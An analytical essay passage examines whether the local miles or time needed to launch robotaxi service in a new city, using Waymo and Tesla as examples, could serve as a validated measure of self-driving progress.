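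Tesla's system will attempt to drive on almost any American road with a customer watching, yet the company has launched its robotaxis city by city, beginning with Austin in June 2025. This suggests that a system that needs little local preparation when supervised may still need a good deal of it before it can operate without a driver. Permits and the cost of local staff could also partly explain the gradual launch.

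### Whether the cost of a new city is a validated measure

The resources needed to bring a system to a new city could become a better measure than any published road score, because they depend on what the system does, not on anyone's opinion about how to weight different factors. So far nobody has collected this data in a form that would pass the three tests.

Measuring in months is unreliable because a service can open gradually, as San Diego's did, and two careful people could then date its launch several weeks apart. Measuring in local miles would be more consistent if everyone stopped counting at the same point, such as when the system's error rate comes within 20% of its rate at home. Two auditors with the company's records should then arrive at nearly the same number.

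To pass the test of prediction, the costs in past cities would have to forecast the cost in a city the company has not yet entered, preferably for a second company too. There is too little public data to check this. Waymo's launch times cover only one company, and Austin took longer than Los Angeles although it came later.

This measure has an advantage in predicting the remaining work, because multiplying the number of places left by the miles each one needs gives a total that a company can plan for. But the forecast is reliable only if the trend is. In the example, the same first city leads to a total of either 200,000 miles or 40 million, depending on the trend.

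The main objection to judging progress by the cost of entering each new city is that companies choose the order of their cities. Waymo began in Phoenix and then went mostly to places with mild winters. A company that enters Tampa after Miami and Orlando may need less preparation because the cities are alike, so its falling costs would be a poor guide to what Boston would cost. If a company instead saves harder cities for later, its cost per city may stay level while its system improves, and outsiders would mistake this for a lack of progress. Correcting for this would require a difficulty score for each city, which nobody has.

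A company could answer the objection by publishing a list of 50 cities where the law allows it to drive and letting an outsider pick ten of them at random. It would then test its system in all ten with a person at the wheel, recording the error rate over the first 20,000 miles in each city. At the rate in the example, that distance would produce about ten errors. The average drop in performance would then apply to the whole list, including the cities that the company would have left until last.

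Without such a draw, launches are most informative when they differ most from earlier ones. In November 2025 Waymo announced plans for Tampa and Minneapolis on the same day. Tampa opened ten months later. Minneapolis has snow on the ground for much of the winter, and Waymo's approved domain in California still excludes widespread snow. The time and local miles Waymo needs to open in Minneapolis will be better evidence about Level 5 than another opening in Florida.
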